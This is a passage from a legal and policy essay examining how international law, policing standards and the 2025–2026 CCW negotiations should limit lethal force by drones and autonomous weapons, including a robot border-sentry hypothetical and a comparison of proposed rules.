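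Shooting to wound is unreliable. Police forces usually train officers to aim at the torso, because arms and legs are small and move quickly, a miss may hit somebody else, and a bullet in the thigh can kill. A man with a shattered knee can still fire a rifle or press a detonator. Wood accepts that some of the wounded would die. He also concedes that the ban on needless injury would not rule out machines that shoot to kill if they were more effective, although he thinks states would first have to demonstrate that they were.

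His argument is strong because it puts defenders of these weapons in a difficult position. If the machines are as accurate and patient as defenders claim, it is hard to see why they must kill so often, and if they are not, much of the humanitarian case for them disappears. Defenders can fairly reply to a general ban that a machine might be better than a soldier at telling fighters from civilians and still be unable to hit a running man's leg. The argument is weaker as a reading of current law, since ordinary bullets are lawful and critics of a duty to capture deny that the rule on superfluous injury extends this far.

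Policing rules already forbid lethal force where something milder would do. Wood's proposal would suit these rules well, since the machine could use non-lethal force by itself and ask a human overseer whenever it calculated that only killing would work. Non-lethal force needs limits too, because electric shocks and rubber bullets sometimes kill, and police may use them only when necessary.

### Must a person decide?

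The demands so far concern performance, and better software might meet them. Heyns also asked whether machines should be allowed to choose whom to kill even if they did it well. In his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, he called for a moratorium while states decided what to do. By April 2015 he had concluded that states should do without fully autonomous weapons even if such weapons could save lives.

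Heyns's reasons start from the ban on "arbitrary" killing. He thought the law had always assumed that a person would make the final decision after asking whether there was any alternative in the case at hand. His other main reason is dignity, because a machine's target cannot appeal to anyone's mercy and is reduced to data by software. Heyns compared writing the rules for such a weapon to a German law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down that law, partly for violating the dignity of the people on board. Heyns argued that in both situations officials decide who dies on the basis of hypothetical cases, when no emergency is forcing them to.

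The best reply is that a person killed by a panicking officer does not get a considered decision either. If the machine would have held its fire, he would surely prefer the machine, and so would his family. Heyns admitted this was a real dilemma, but his answer would make some people die to uphold a principle about how others are killed. His argument is strongest when the officer and the machine are about equally safe, and becomes harder to accept the more lives the machine would save.

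Heyns accepted some automatic triggers. He imagined snipers who have each chosen a hostage-taker but must fire at the same moment, so a computer releases the shots once they all have a clear line. He thought this lawful because people had chosen every target and the computer only timed the shots. This distinction is useful for policing because it would let officers use a machine's speed to save lives in the rare cases where seconds matter, as long as someone had already judged that this particular person must be stopped.

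Maya Brehm reaches a similar conclusion in *Defending the Boundary* (Geneva Academy, 2017), which uses a sentry weapon guarding a border or perimeter as its main example. She argues that officials engaged in policing must assess the threat each person poses and the need to use force against that person, which leaves little room for a weapon that fires on its own. Amnesty International (2021) goes further and says that police must never delegate decisions on force to machines.

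One can object that software also examines the individual. A rule such as "fire if he aims a gun at somebody" responds to what a particular man is doing, and a police officer applies much the same rule from her training. But whoever wrote the machine's rule, or chose its training examples, did not know about this man. An officer can notice that he is holding the pistol by the barrel in order to hand it over. Brehm's argument therefore depends partly on how well software handles situations that nobody foresaw, and would lose some force if software became good at this. Even then, it would be a problem that no official had made the judgment the law expects of one.

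*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky 2025) tries to make an objection that does not depend on how well autonomous weapons perform. It assumes that the weapons may obey the law of war better than soldiers do, but objects that they would use all the force the law allows. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never obliges them to. The paper quotes George Orwell, who in the Spanish Civil War did not shoot an enemy running along a trench because the man was holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have killed him. A person can always decline to fire, for a good reason or none, and Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom keeps some humanity in war. They want a person to be able to intervene while the weapon is engaging its target.

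Shany and Shereshevsky accept two limits to their argument. If machines greatly reduced suffering, that might outweigh it. And if makers built machines that held back where the law allows them to fire, part of the objection would weaken, though programmers would still have arranged that restraint. They see little sign that states plan to build such machines. Their argument is also weak where it values the mere possibility that a soldier might decide, even on a whim, not to shoot. A machine programmed to spare one target in twenty at random would leave the outcome open too, but hardly anyone would call it humane. People admire Orwell for seeing a fellow human being, which brings back the argument about compassion that Shany and Shereshevsky had hoped not to rely on alone.

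Their argument also fits war better than policing. The wartime targeting rules permit much unnecessary killing, so a soldier's freedom to hold back can save many lives. Policing rules already forbid nearly all of it. In the cases where they still allow killing, a gunman is about to kill someone, and an officer who holds back on a whim lets the victim die. Shany, who sat on the UN Human Rights Committee when it adopted General Comment 36, nevertheless thinks human rights law gives a firmer basis than the law of war for requiring human control, because it protects dignity and autonomy directly. He and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law could require human control even in war, since the law of war does not address it. They admit that states may not accept this.

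### A sentry and a man at the fence

A hypothetical robot guards a border fence in a country at peace. It has a thermal camera, a floodlight, a loudspeaker and a machine gun. A village lies 400 metres behind it, and two guards sit in a hut ten minutes away, in radio contact. At two in the morning, the camera detects somebody walking towards the fence.

The robot first has to decide whether someone walking at night is a concern. It sends the picture to the guards. Walking at night does not justify any force, and if the robot is in doubt, it should keep watching.

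At 50 metres the robot switches on the floodlight and tells the man, in several languages, to stop. He keeps walking, but he is no more dangerous than he was a minute ago. The robot can detect that he hasn't obeyed, but it can't tell whether he has understood.

He then cuts the wire and climbs through, which is a crime. The guards may arrest him, and they set off by car. Under the policing rules the robot may not fire to stop him from crossing, because a crossing does not threaten life. It can follow him, block the path and keep the light on him.

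Suppose a man puts a hand inside his coat. A guard standing in front of him might reasonably fear a gun, and the ruling in the Gibraltar case, McCann v. United Kingdom, could excuse the guard for shooting him by mistake. A robot has no life to lose, so it would not have that excuse. It would have to wait to see what the man takes out, which might be a phone.

Suppose instead that he fires a pistol at the robot. On Heyns's reading, the robot is still not allowed to kill him, because he is only damaging equipment. But disabling a sentry can be the first stage of an attack on the people behind it. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to knock out remote-controlled guns along the Gaza fence, and its fighters then broke through and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The policing rules can take account of that risk, but the robot would need evidence that the people behind it were in immediate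 danger. One man with a pistol, 400 metres from a sleeping village, is not seconds away from harming anyone there, and the robot can stay between him and the houses while the guards approach.

The guards arrive, and he turns the pistol on them. If no lesser force would stop him in time, the rules now allow a lethal shot. Until now a person at a screen has had minutes for each decision, so the robot has had no need to fire on its own. Here it might react sooner than either guard and save one of their lives. But if he was turning to throw the pistol down and the robot misread the movement, it kills a man who is surrendering.

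If he is hit and falls, the robot must stop firing, call for medical help and save its recording, including the pictures from the minutes when nothing happened. If the fence had been a front line and the man an enemy soldier, the army could have verified who he was and then killed him without a warning while he was still walking towards the wire.

Before they deliver the robot, the makers must also decide what it should do if the radio link fails just as the man raises the pistol. On Heyns's view, it must hold its fire unless someone has already chosen him as a target, even though a guard may die. On Arkin's reasoning, it could shoot if its software interprets a raised pistol correctly often enough.

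## What rule could make the attacker's safety count in law?

The robot at the border fence has to follow the policing rules because its country is at peace. Kahn's argument would extend those rules to war whenever one side is safe. A legal version might require an attacker to follow the policing rules if the people under attack cannot harm its personnel. Soldiers could learn this rule quickly, but to apply it, somebody must decide whose danger counts, how much danger is enough, and when to measure it.

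### Uncrewed is not the same as safe

Most drone pilots in the war in Ukraine are exposed to attack, unlike the Reaper crews that people who favour such a rule usually have in mind. They fly small attack drones, many with a range of only ten or twenty kilometres, from cellars and dugouts within reach of enemy artillery, glide bombs and drones. Each side hunts the other's crews by tracing their radio signals, looking for their antennas or following a drone home. Russia's specialist formation Rubicon concentrates on Ukrainian drone crews and supply roads. Ukraine awards its units points for confirmed hits, which they can spend on equipment, and it has awarded more points for a Russian drone pilot than for an infantryman.

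A rule that applied to all drones would therefore give the wrong result in Ukraine. It would hold a drone pilot in a cellar near the front to the policing rules and leave a rocket crew far behind him with the full wartime permission, although he may be in more danger. If risk is the reason for the rule, the rule has to depend on the attacker's risk rather than the type of weapon.

Losing a machine cannot count as risk either. Enemark notes that the Reaper has been useful mainly against technologically weak opponents, in largely uncontested airspace. In the spring of 2025 the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks. The losses were serious for the US Air Force, but they put the crews in no more danger than before.

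The rule could count only the danger to the people who carry out a particular attack. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones at Russian air bases from lorries that it had smuggled deep into Russia. Ukraine said that its agents had already left the country. Nobody at the bases could have hurt the drone pilots, so the rule would have let Ukraine destroy the bombers but not attack the airmen beside them, unless those airmen were about to kill somebody. The airmen's own missions are nearly as safe, since Russian bombers launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities from deep inside Russian airspace. Both sides would therefore have to follow the policing rules in some of their most important operations, even in one of the century's bloodiest wars.

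Renic avoids this result by assessing the risk that each force imposes on the other across the whole conflict. But under his approach, commanders would not know whether a single successful attack on a launch crew ended the restriction for the entire campaign or, if not, for how long.

The rule must also specify when the attacker's risk is measured. In the Kosovo war, Serbian fire brought down two aircraft in more than 10,000 NATO strike sorties, so the chance of losing an aircraft on any one sortie was roughly one in 5,000. That looks almost riskless in hindsight, but nobody could have promised the crews that result on the first night. The threshold for risk is just as hard to set. Olsthoorn reports that the dominant view among soldiers is that killing with uncrewed systems differs little from bombing from high altitude. They have a point, and a rule that covered the Reaper drone but not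 high-altitude bombers would need a justification.

The people the rule protects would not know that it protected them. Whether the operators could lawfully attack the man in the farmhouse while he slept would depend on where they were sitting. He could lose his protection on the day his group bought a missile able to reach their base, even if he never went near it.

### One law for both sides

The law of war gives soldiers on both sides the same permissions, whichever side is in the right. Under a risk rule, operators who face no danger could not fire at a sleeping fighter, but he could kill their launch crew in its sleep if he reached it. Kretzmer (2005), in *Targeted Killing of Suspected Terrorists*, argued that a war model of the law cannot work if only one side has combatants. He was criticising the theory that all members of terrorist groups are civilians, but a risk rule would create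 the same imbalance.

Supporters can answer that the rule would be the same for everyone, since any side that faces no risk would have to follow policing standards. The duty to take precautions already works this way, because an army with good sensors has to check its targets more carefully than one without them. This is a fair reply on formal equality. But the duty to take precautions protects civilians, whom neither side may attack anyway, while a risk rule would require the stronger army to spare people who are trying to kill its soldiers or its allies. A treaty on the subject would achieve little without the stronger armies.

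Such a treaty would also have to deal with prisoners. Kahn wanted to protect conscripts, but if a state applied the policing rules to them in full, they would lose their immunity from trial for ordinary fighting. The drafters would have to adopt only policing's limits on killing.

### Buying a way out

An army could escape a risk rule by putting its own people in danger. A commander who wanted to bomb a camp might send a crewed jet within range of the camp's guns, or station a patrol nearby. Strawser condemns such needless risk, and it would not make the people in the camp any safer. The commander might also choose a cruder weapon, such as a howitzer within range of enemy fire, whose crew cannot see whether there are children in the camp.

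Issacharoff and Pildes (2013), in *Targeted Warfare*, think that critics of drones neglect this kind of comparison. They expect that using American ground troops instead in Yemen or on Pakistan's frontier would lead to far more deaths among both civilians and fighters. They think soldiers are most likely to use too much force when they are young, frightened and under attack, and they cite an air force officer who moved to drones and valued being able "to think clearly at zero knots and one G". They also treat the fear that safe weapons make force too easy as an old objection to every attempt to make war more humane. Florence Nightingale at first opposed founding the Red Cross because she thought it would relieve governments of their own duties and so "make war more easy".

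They offer no figures for this comparison, and it assumes that the government would have attacked anyway. The United States is unlikely to have sent in troops for each of the 473 strikes in its official count. Issacharoff and Pildes accept that a state without drones would sometimes use no force. So the argument from incentives is strong on a battlefield, where the army will fight with whatever it has, but much weaker for distant strikes that only a drone makes practical.

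Supporters of a risk rule can partly repair it by basing it on foreseeable facts. The law generally judges an attack by what the attacker could know beforehand. As Kretzmer points out, proportionality depends on the information available at the time, whatever the actual results. A risk rule could similarly depend on the danger that a reasonable commander would have expected when planning the attack, and ignore any danger he accepted for no military reason. Sending a patrol as a pretext would then make no difference. The commander would make the estimate, and investigators could review it later.

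This still leaves open how much danger is enough. Wherever the drafters set the threshold, a tiny increase in expected danger could cross it and restore the full permission to kill a sleeping man. A gradual rule, under which a safer attacker must do more to avoid killing, would prevent that abrupt change. But safety would then matter mainly because it lets the attacker do other things, such as wait, look again or send for soldiers. Several lawyers have proposed rules based on those options or on some other fact.

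### Where the strike takes place

The proposal closest to a risk rule is a duty to capture whenever feasible, which Goodman, Blum and the Red Cross have put forward in different versions. Its known weakness is that when attackers can kill at no risk to themselves, any attempt at capture looks dangerous by comparison.

Kretzmer reduces this problem by asking who controls the territory. He thought the policing rules unworkable against a group that attacks from a country whose government cannot or will not stop it. He thought the wartime rules far too loose, since they would let a state kill anyone it claimed was an active member. For armed conflicts with such groups he proposed a "mixed model", which keeps the human rights requirement that killing be absolutely necessary but adapts it to the circumstances. A state may kill a suspect only if:

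- it has no reasonable possibility of arresting and trying him, either because it does not control the area or because whoever does cannot or will not act
- it has credible evidence that he is actively planning or preparing further attacks
- nothing else would stop those attacks, and there is a high probability that it will not get another chance.

He also presumes against a strike that puts civilians in real danger, and requires a thorough investigation of every targeted killing.

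Kretzmer applied this rule to the 2002 American strike on al-Harithi in Yemen. He could not tell whether the United States was preventing an attack or punishing al-Harithi for past ones. Yemeni soldiers had reportedly died trying to arrest him, which suggests that arrest was not realistic. But if Yemen could have arrested him, its consent would not have made the strike lawful.

Control can also change. On Kretzmer's account, Israel could not lawfully have carried out targeted killings in the West Bank while it occupied the whole territory. It had some case for them after it handed the main Palestinian towns to the Palestinian Authority in the 1990s, but lost that case when its army retook control of the towns from 2002. The Red Cross's test of actual necessity also requires more restraint as an army gains more control over an area, but it covers every kind of armed conflict and does not require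 evidence of a planned attack.

Tests of control have a serious flaw when applied to remote weapons. A state that fights only with drones never holds ground, so it avoids the strictest category. A drone that circles over a man for a week gives its operators great power over him but no means of arresting him.

Jennifer Daskal, an American law professor, proposed in 2013 that the standard should depend on distance from the fighting. Inside a zone of active hostilities, a state could rely on the wartime rules. Outside it, the state could kill only people involved in a specific and imminent attack and operational leaders who pose a significant and continuing threat. A recruiter, or an ordinary fighter who had left the front, could not be targeted unless he was involved in such an attack. The state would also need clear and convincing evidence and have to use the least harmful means that would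 work. Strikes on unidentified people based on their patterns of behaviour would be unlawful outside the zone.

Daskal's main reasons concern where an attack happens. Heavy fighting often makes arrests and careful checks impossible. People who live near it know they are in danger, unlike customers at a café in Paris. A man who once attended a training camp is more likely to be a fighter if he is near the front than thousands of miles away. But she also relies on the attacker's safety, arguing that the United States owed extra precautions against error and abuse in Yemen and Somalia because it picked out its targets there without time pressure and with almost no danger to its own troops.

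Daskal would draw the zone around the provinces where fighting is under way or likely, and would prefer that the state or the Security Council declare it publicly. But a state could create a zone by attacking more heavily, just as it could meet the tests for armed conflict that way. Daskal admits that she cannot fully solve this problem, but points out that a state escalating outside the zone would be limited to a narrower list of targets. Corn, in *Geography of Armed Conflict*, calls the search for geographical limits a "red herring". His objection has some force for the camp in the mountains, since fighters there may launch attacks far away, though Daskal would let a state strike the camp's leaders. The United States drew a similar line in its rules of May 2013, so the idea is workable at least as policy.

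### Proof about the person, and a person to weigh it

Issacharoff and Pildes begin with how a target is identified. In older wars a uniform identified the enemy, and an army clerk was as lawful a target as a gunner. Members of armed groups wear no uniforms, so a government has to work out each person's role and what he has done. They argue that the American government was already doing this away from active battlefields in 2013, making judgments about individuals much as a court does. They expected the practice to become law, with more review inside the military and by judges.

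On one view, the attacker's safety is legally irrelevant. Its proponents call the idea that force from a distance raises new legal questions a myth, and cite catapults, longbows and the American crews who flew from the Midwest to bomb Serbia and returned home. They say restraint is needed because it is hard to know who the enemy is, a difficulty that infantry searching a village for fighters in civilian clothes would also face.

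Issacharoff and Pildes recognise that if officials must judge individual responsibility before they kill, people will ask why a criminal court should not do it. American practice also does not fit their prediction that states would make such judgments. The current American rules apply the threat test to the group, and the government attacked the drug boats without publishing evidence about individual crew members. The Israeli judgment of 2006 supports their view better. Even where states do judge individual responsibility, proving it does not show that killing is necessary. Officials could prove beyond doubt that the man in the farmhouse makes bombs, but he would still be asleep, and soldiers an hour away might be able to capture him.

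Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, focus on how the state decides. They are dissatisfied with both sides of the usual argument about autonomous weapons, one of which looks only at results while the other objects to the machines whatever the results. They treat modern warfare as a form of executive power over individuals, like that of an immigration office or a tax authority. Administrative law requires officials with such power to use discretion in each case rather than apply a fixed formula. Because an autonomous weapon follows a process that people settled in advance, they conclude that it is unlawful.

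Kalpouzos (2020) reaches a similar position by a different argument in *Double Elevation*. He thinks military technology is meant to raise its users above both their enemies and their own human failings, and that lawyers contribute to this when they treat law as something a programmer could turn into code. He wants the law of war to depend on people using their judgment, emotions and imagination in particular situations. He also doubts that campaigners will obtain a ban on autonomous weapons.

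Using the robot sentry would breach a duty to use discretion, even if the sentry never made a mistake. The duty would do little to restrict the Reaper, because a person decides on each of its attacks. That person could carefully consider the man in the farmhouse and then kill him in his sleep, as the wartime rules allow. Administrative law usually also requires reasons and reasonable decisions, so judges might eventually use it to develop limits on killing. But the content of those limits would have to come from one of the other proposals.

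### A standard for force short of war

Some philosophers favor a separate standard for drone strikes, raids and other limited force. Walzer suggested in 2006 that such force needs its own theory, now called *jus ad vim*. The political theorist Daniel Brunstetter, who has done most to develop it, argues that a state using limited force must consider the risk of escalation into war and accept tighter limits on the harm it does than it would in war. This standard would suit a strike on a camp far from any battlefield, which is too violent to count as policing and too small to count as war.

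The proposal needs a way to tell when the middle standard applies. Rosen (2022), in *The Morality of Force in Asymmetric Warfare*, argues that nobody has supplied one. Rosen finds that the theory does not explain why the special features of these conflicts should change the morality of killing in defence. If the reason is that the conflicts are small, a government can stay under the looser standard by dividing a war into many small strikes. Rosen makes the same objection to Walzer's tradition as a whole, because its followers apply one morality to conventional wars and another to conflicts with armed groups without convincingly explaining what triggers the change.

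Rosen herself would do without a trigger. Like McMahan, she would judge killing in war by the same principles as killing in ordinary life, person by person, and she applies this to American operations to kill or capture terrorists. This removes the border dispute but brings back Dill and Shue's objection that a soldier often cannot find out what an individual enemy is responsible for. Her approach is therefore easier to apply to the few carefully planned strikes she has in mind than to an army of hundreds of thousands.

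### Four cases

Four cases show how far these rules agree. At a front line where both sides have drones, a drone pilot in a cellar has found an enemy soldier asleep in a dugout. In a remote valley that no police or soldiers can reach, a drone is following a lone bomb-maker who belongs to an armed group. At sea, a drone is following a boat that may be carrying drugs, and a coast guard ship is a few hours away. At a peaceful border, a robot sentry has detected a man climbing through the fence, and human guards are ten minutes away. The table treats each proposed rule as if it were the only limit on the attacker, which makes the gaps easier to see.

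| Rule | Front line | Remote valley | Suspect boat | Border sentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | May kill him | Disputed; may kill him if the law of war applies there | Must stop the boat and arrest the crew | Must arrest him |
| No risk, so policing rules | May kill him, since the pilot is in danger | Only to stop an imminent threat to life | Must arrest, while only the drone is involved | Must arrest, while only the robot is there |
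| Capture if feasible | May kill him, unless he can safely be taken | May kill him | Must arrest | Must arrest |
| Control over the place (Kretzmer's version) | Made for other conflicts; no control, so no duty to arrest | Only if he is preparing attacks and this is probably the last chance | Must arrest | Must arrest |
| Distance from the fighting | May kill him | Only if he is a leader or is working on an imminent attack | No strike | No shot |
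| Individual proof of threat | May kill him; his uniform is enough | May kill him if the evidence about him is good | No strike without evidence about each man | No shot at an unknown man |
| Human discretion | May kill him if a person decides | May kill him if a person decides | May strike if a person decides | The robot may not fire by itself |
| Force short of war | Does not apply | May strike, with extra restraint | Depends on whether smuggling counts as a security threat | Does not apply; policing rules |

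Current law already reaches the right result in the boat and border cases, because neither involves an armed conflict. A risk rule would reach the same result for a worse reason. The boat's crew should not be killed for smuggling, whether or not the coast guard is in danger. If the attacker's safety were the only ground for restraint, the restraint would end as soon as the coast guard drew alongside or the border guards got out of their car. Under policing rules, the guards could then defend themselves, but they would still have to try to arrest the man.

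A duty to capture also fails on its own, but in a different way. If the coast guard ship were two days away and the boat about to disappear, capture would no longer be feasible, and the duty would not prevent a strike. The policing rules would still forbid it, for the same reason that they require an officer to let a harmless thief escape. The duty to capture can therefore limit a permission to kill that another rule grants, but it cannot grant one. The same is true of human discretion. People ordered every attack on the boats, so human discretion would not have saved anyone aboard.

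The disagreement is about the bomb-maker in the valley. The plain risk rule would protect him until he was about to set off a bomb or send somebody to do it. If nobody can arrest him, he can go on working for months while his bombs kill people. The duty to capture gives him no protection. Daskal's answer depends on whether the bomb-maker counts as a leader. Operators may find that hard to judge from the air in a place where they have few informants, and a mistake would be irreversible. A rule of individual proof would permit killing him on evidence that he makes bombs, even if he had not built one for a year.

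Kretzmer's version comes closest to making the attacker's safety count in the valley, though it doesn't mention safety. The operators may fire only if they will probably have no later chance to prevent the attacks. Commandos who have walked for three nights to reach the valley may well have no other chance, but a drone crew that can watch the man all week, replacing drones as they run low on fuel, nearly always has one. The crew would have to wait until he loaded a bomb into a car or seemed likely to slip away. The rule therefore restricts a safe and patient attacker more than an exposed one, and it depends on facts that both would know when they planned the attack. Its weakness is that a crew can always fear losing sight of him under cloud or trees, so investigators would need the recordings to check whether the fear was reasonable.

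At the front line, nearly every rule lets the pilot fire. Machines are making capture less rare there. Ukraine's points scheme has awarded far more points for capturing a soldier than for killing one, largely because Ukraine wants prisoners to exchange, but it does not require pilots to capture anyone. Only the duty to use human discretion could make much difference to the pilot in the cellar. If jamming cuts the link to his drone and its software then chooses a soldier to attack, the attack would break that duty, however much danger the pilot is in.

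## How do the autonomous weapons negotiations treat the question?

States have negotiated at length about only one of the rules in that table, the requirement that a person use judgement in each attack. They have discussed it in Geneva for about twelve years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a new rule.

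### Why the talks start from the law of war

The CCW is a law-of-war treaty that applies only in armed conflict. States extended it to civil wars in 2001, but expressly excluded riots and other violence too limited to count as armed conflict. The mandate of the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons, as the United Nations (2022) recorded it, lists the UN Charter and the law of war as its main legal guides and does not mention human rights law.

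The talks therefore leave out police robots like the one in Dallas, sentries at peaceful borders, and strikes on terrorism suspects or smugglers outside armed conflict. The policing rules already apply to all of these, and a CCW agreement would not change that. But the UN's principles on police firearms date from 1990, and the CCW talks will not settle how an armed police machine should warn people or who must approve its shots. In *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a women's peace organisation's report on the group's March session, Varella (2026) argues that AI is already harming people in border control and policing as well as in war.

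The talks also leave out remotely piloted drones, because they cover only autonomous weapons. They may leave out some weapons with a good deal of autonomy too. On 4 September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood its definition. According to the United Nations transcript, a weapon counts as autonomous if it picks its own targets from a whole class, such as enemy tanks. A weapon apparently does not count if it attacks what he called a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation.

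On that reading, a missile that steers itself to the farmhouse after people have identified the man inside would probably not count as an autonomous weapon. The negotiations leave out nearly all the uses of force that started the argument about risk, from the bombing of Serbia to the strikes on drug boats.

### The rolling text of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that in den Bosch revised after each round of talks. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, sets out elements for an instrument whose legal status the states had not decided.

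Most of its prohibitions repeat the law of war. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that cause unnecessary suffering, and may not direct them at civilians. A more specific clause forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. None of these clauses protects a known fighter who is not yet out of the fight. An army could use an autonomous weapon against the man in the farmhouse on the same terms as a missile, with no duty to warn him, capture him or try milder force.

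The clause on human control leaves the choice of law more open. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). Human control is thus a way to obey whichever law applies, and the clause does not choose between the wartime targeting rules and the policing rules.

The rolling text then lists measures that states "should" take, including a responsible chain of command, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and limits on its types of target, area, duration of operation and number of attacks. One measure would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would let a weapon attack a tank but not a sleeping soldier. But the clause's stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians, and its critics did not think it was enough to protect fighters.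 Human Rights Watch objected that the draft's prohibitions largely restated existing law, and asked states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Some other passages leave room for human rights law. Legal reviews of new weapons would assess whether "international law" prohibits them, without limiting this to the law of war. Another clause repeats the old principle that where no treaty applies, the "principles of humanity" protect combatants as well as civilians. But the duty to investigate incidents covers only possible violations of the law of war.

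### Should the text name human rights law?

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then the chair had proposed that states may use autonomous weapons only in accordance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, shows three positions.

| Wording | Who favoured or accepted it | Effect on human rights law |
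|---|---|---|
| "applicable international law, in particular IHL" | Panama, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Ukraine, Norway, Colombia, Finland, Denmark, United Arab Emirates, Bulgaria | Includes it wherever it applies |
| "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict" | United States (which proposed it), United Kingdom, Canada, Australia | Leaves its role in war open, and does not cover peacetime |
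| "applicable IHL" | Israel | Leaves it out |

Panama's delegate argued that the law of war is not the only law that applies in armed conflict, and mentioned human rights law. Bangladesh listed "applicable human rights obligations" among several bodies of law that might be relevant, and said this would not add to states' duties. Pakistan thought the American wording "would tell only part of the story", partly because some duties arise before anyone plans an attack. Ukraine's delegate said human rights law was often cited as an example of other law that applies in war, and added the law of the sea, air and space. Ukraine had a practical interest in this, since it had won a human rights judgment against Russia the year before.

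Israel objected that the broader wording risked "importing obligations from other legal regimes" and maintained that the existing law of war is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. This is consistent with its view that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights does not apply outside its territory. But Israel was willing to consider the American wording, and Norway was too, though less eagerly. Norway's delegate read that wording as covering human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. The two states could accept the same phrase despite their opposite views because it did not settle their disagreement.

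Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, welcomed the phrase "in particular IHL" because it recognised other relevant law, including human rights law. The organisation wanted the text to name human rights law, but was willing to leave that for later negotiations.

A state's human rights duties come from custom and the treaties it has joined, whatever a CCW text contains. Even an explicit reference to human rights law would not make the policing rules apply on a battlefield, since the UN Human Rights Committee generally accepts killings that comply with the law of war. The reference would matter more for investigations and planning, and it would weaken the position of governments that deny owing the right to life to people abroad. The phrase "applicable in armed conflict" also has a drawback that delegates discussed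 less. It confines the rule to war, so it gives no protection to a person who meets an armed robot at a peaceful border.

### What survived in September 2026

On 3 September, the day before the session was due to end, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft and explained his changes, according to another United Nations transcript. He had aligned the disputed paragraph with the CCW's preamble, which refers to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict. He had also removed a paragraph against making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Some states would not accept "shall" there because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties.

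The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the definition it contains a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, a meeting at which the parties take stock of the treaty every five years or so. By his account, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed elements contain:

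- a definition of autonomous weapons
- confirmation that the law of war applies to them, with related prohibitions
- a requirement of control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict"
- measures to reduce risks during a weapon's development and use
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

Negotiators had apparently accepted the American wording on the law and a change of word order, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel had wanted the new order because the original might suggest that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. Pakistan had objected that with "human" attached only to "judgement", readers might think a machine could control itself. Norway, Finland and others accepted the new order as part of a compromise. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood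 the phrase to create no standard beyond the existing law of war.

These words may have practical effects. Varella quotes the reported terms of a contract between OpenAI and the US military, under which the company's software will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If international law does not itself require human control, that promise depends on American law and department policy, which the department can change.

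Austria told the preparatory committee that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also says the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but describes it as a sufficient basis for negotiations. Russia welcomed the report but rejected the case for any new restrictions, arguing that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

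### Has any state proposed a rule about the attacker's safety?

No state appears to have proposed a special limit on lethal force by autonomous systems that face no risk. The rolling text contains no such rule, the chair mentioned none in his summary of the agreed elements, and the delegations that debated human control in September did not suggest one. The states whose forces are safest would bear most of the burden, and they are among the most reluctant to accept new limits of any kind. States that want a treaty have other arguments, mainly the protection of civilians and the need for somebody to answer for mistakes.

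Danger to the attacker's own side came up as a reason for less human control. Ireland had proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for anybody to intervene. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway answered that Ireland's wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a fresh judgement to the weapon if the law calls for one.

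Singapore's objection is convincing for a ship under missile attack. It does not help a state that sends an autonomous weapon to search a valley for fighters who cannot reach any of its people, because that state does not have to act within seconds.

The American proposals came closest to making the attacker's risk matter. The US delegate said that the law of war always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm, but that how thorough these must be depends on what is feasible, including how much time there is. People would have to be able to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack only "to the extent feasible". Danger to the attacker can make a precaution unfeasible, so a safe attacker would have to do more under this approach. No delegation drew that conclusion, and the United States presumably wanted the word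 "feasible" for its flexibility.

### The ICRC's proposal to spare people

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), circulated in August, asked states to add two rules. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. That would exclude a civilian bus that has carried troops, which is a military objective only because of its use and may be back in civilian service by the time a weapon finds it.

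The ICRC gave three reasons for the first rule. It could hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. It feared that such weapons would spread to armed groups and criminals. It also warned that police and security forces might use them, which would probably be incompatible with the human rights rule that force must be a last resort. The policing standard therefore entered the CCW talks mainly as a reason to ban a weapon of war.

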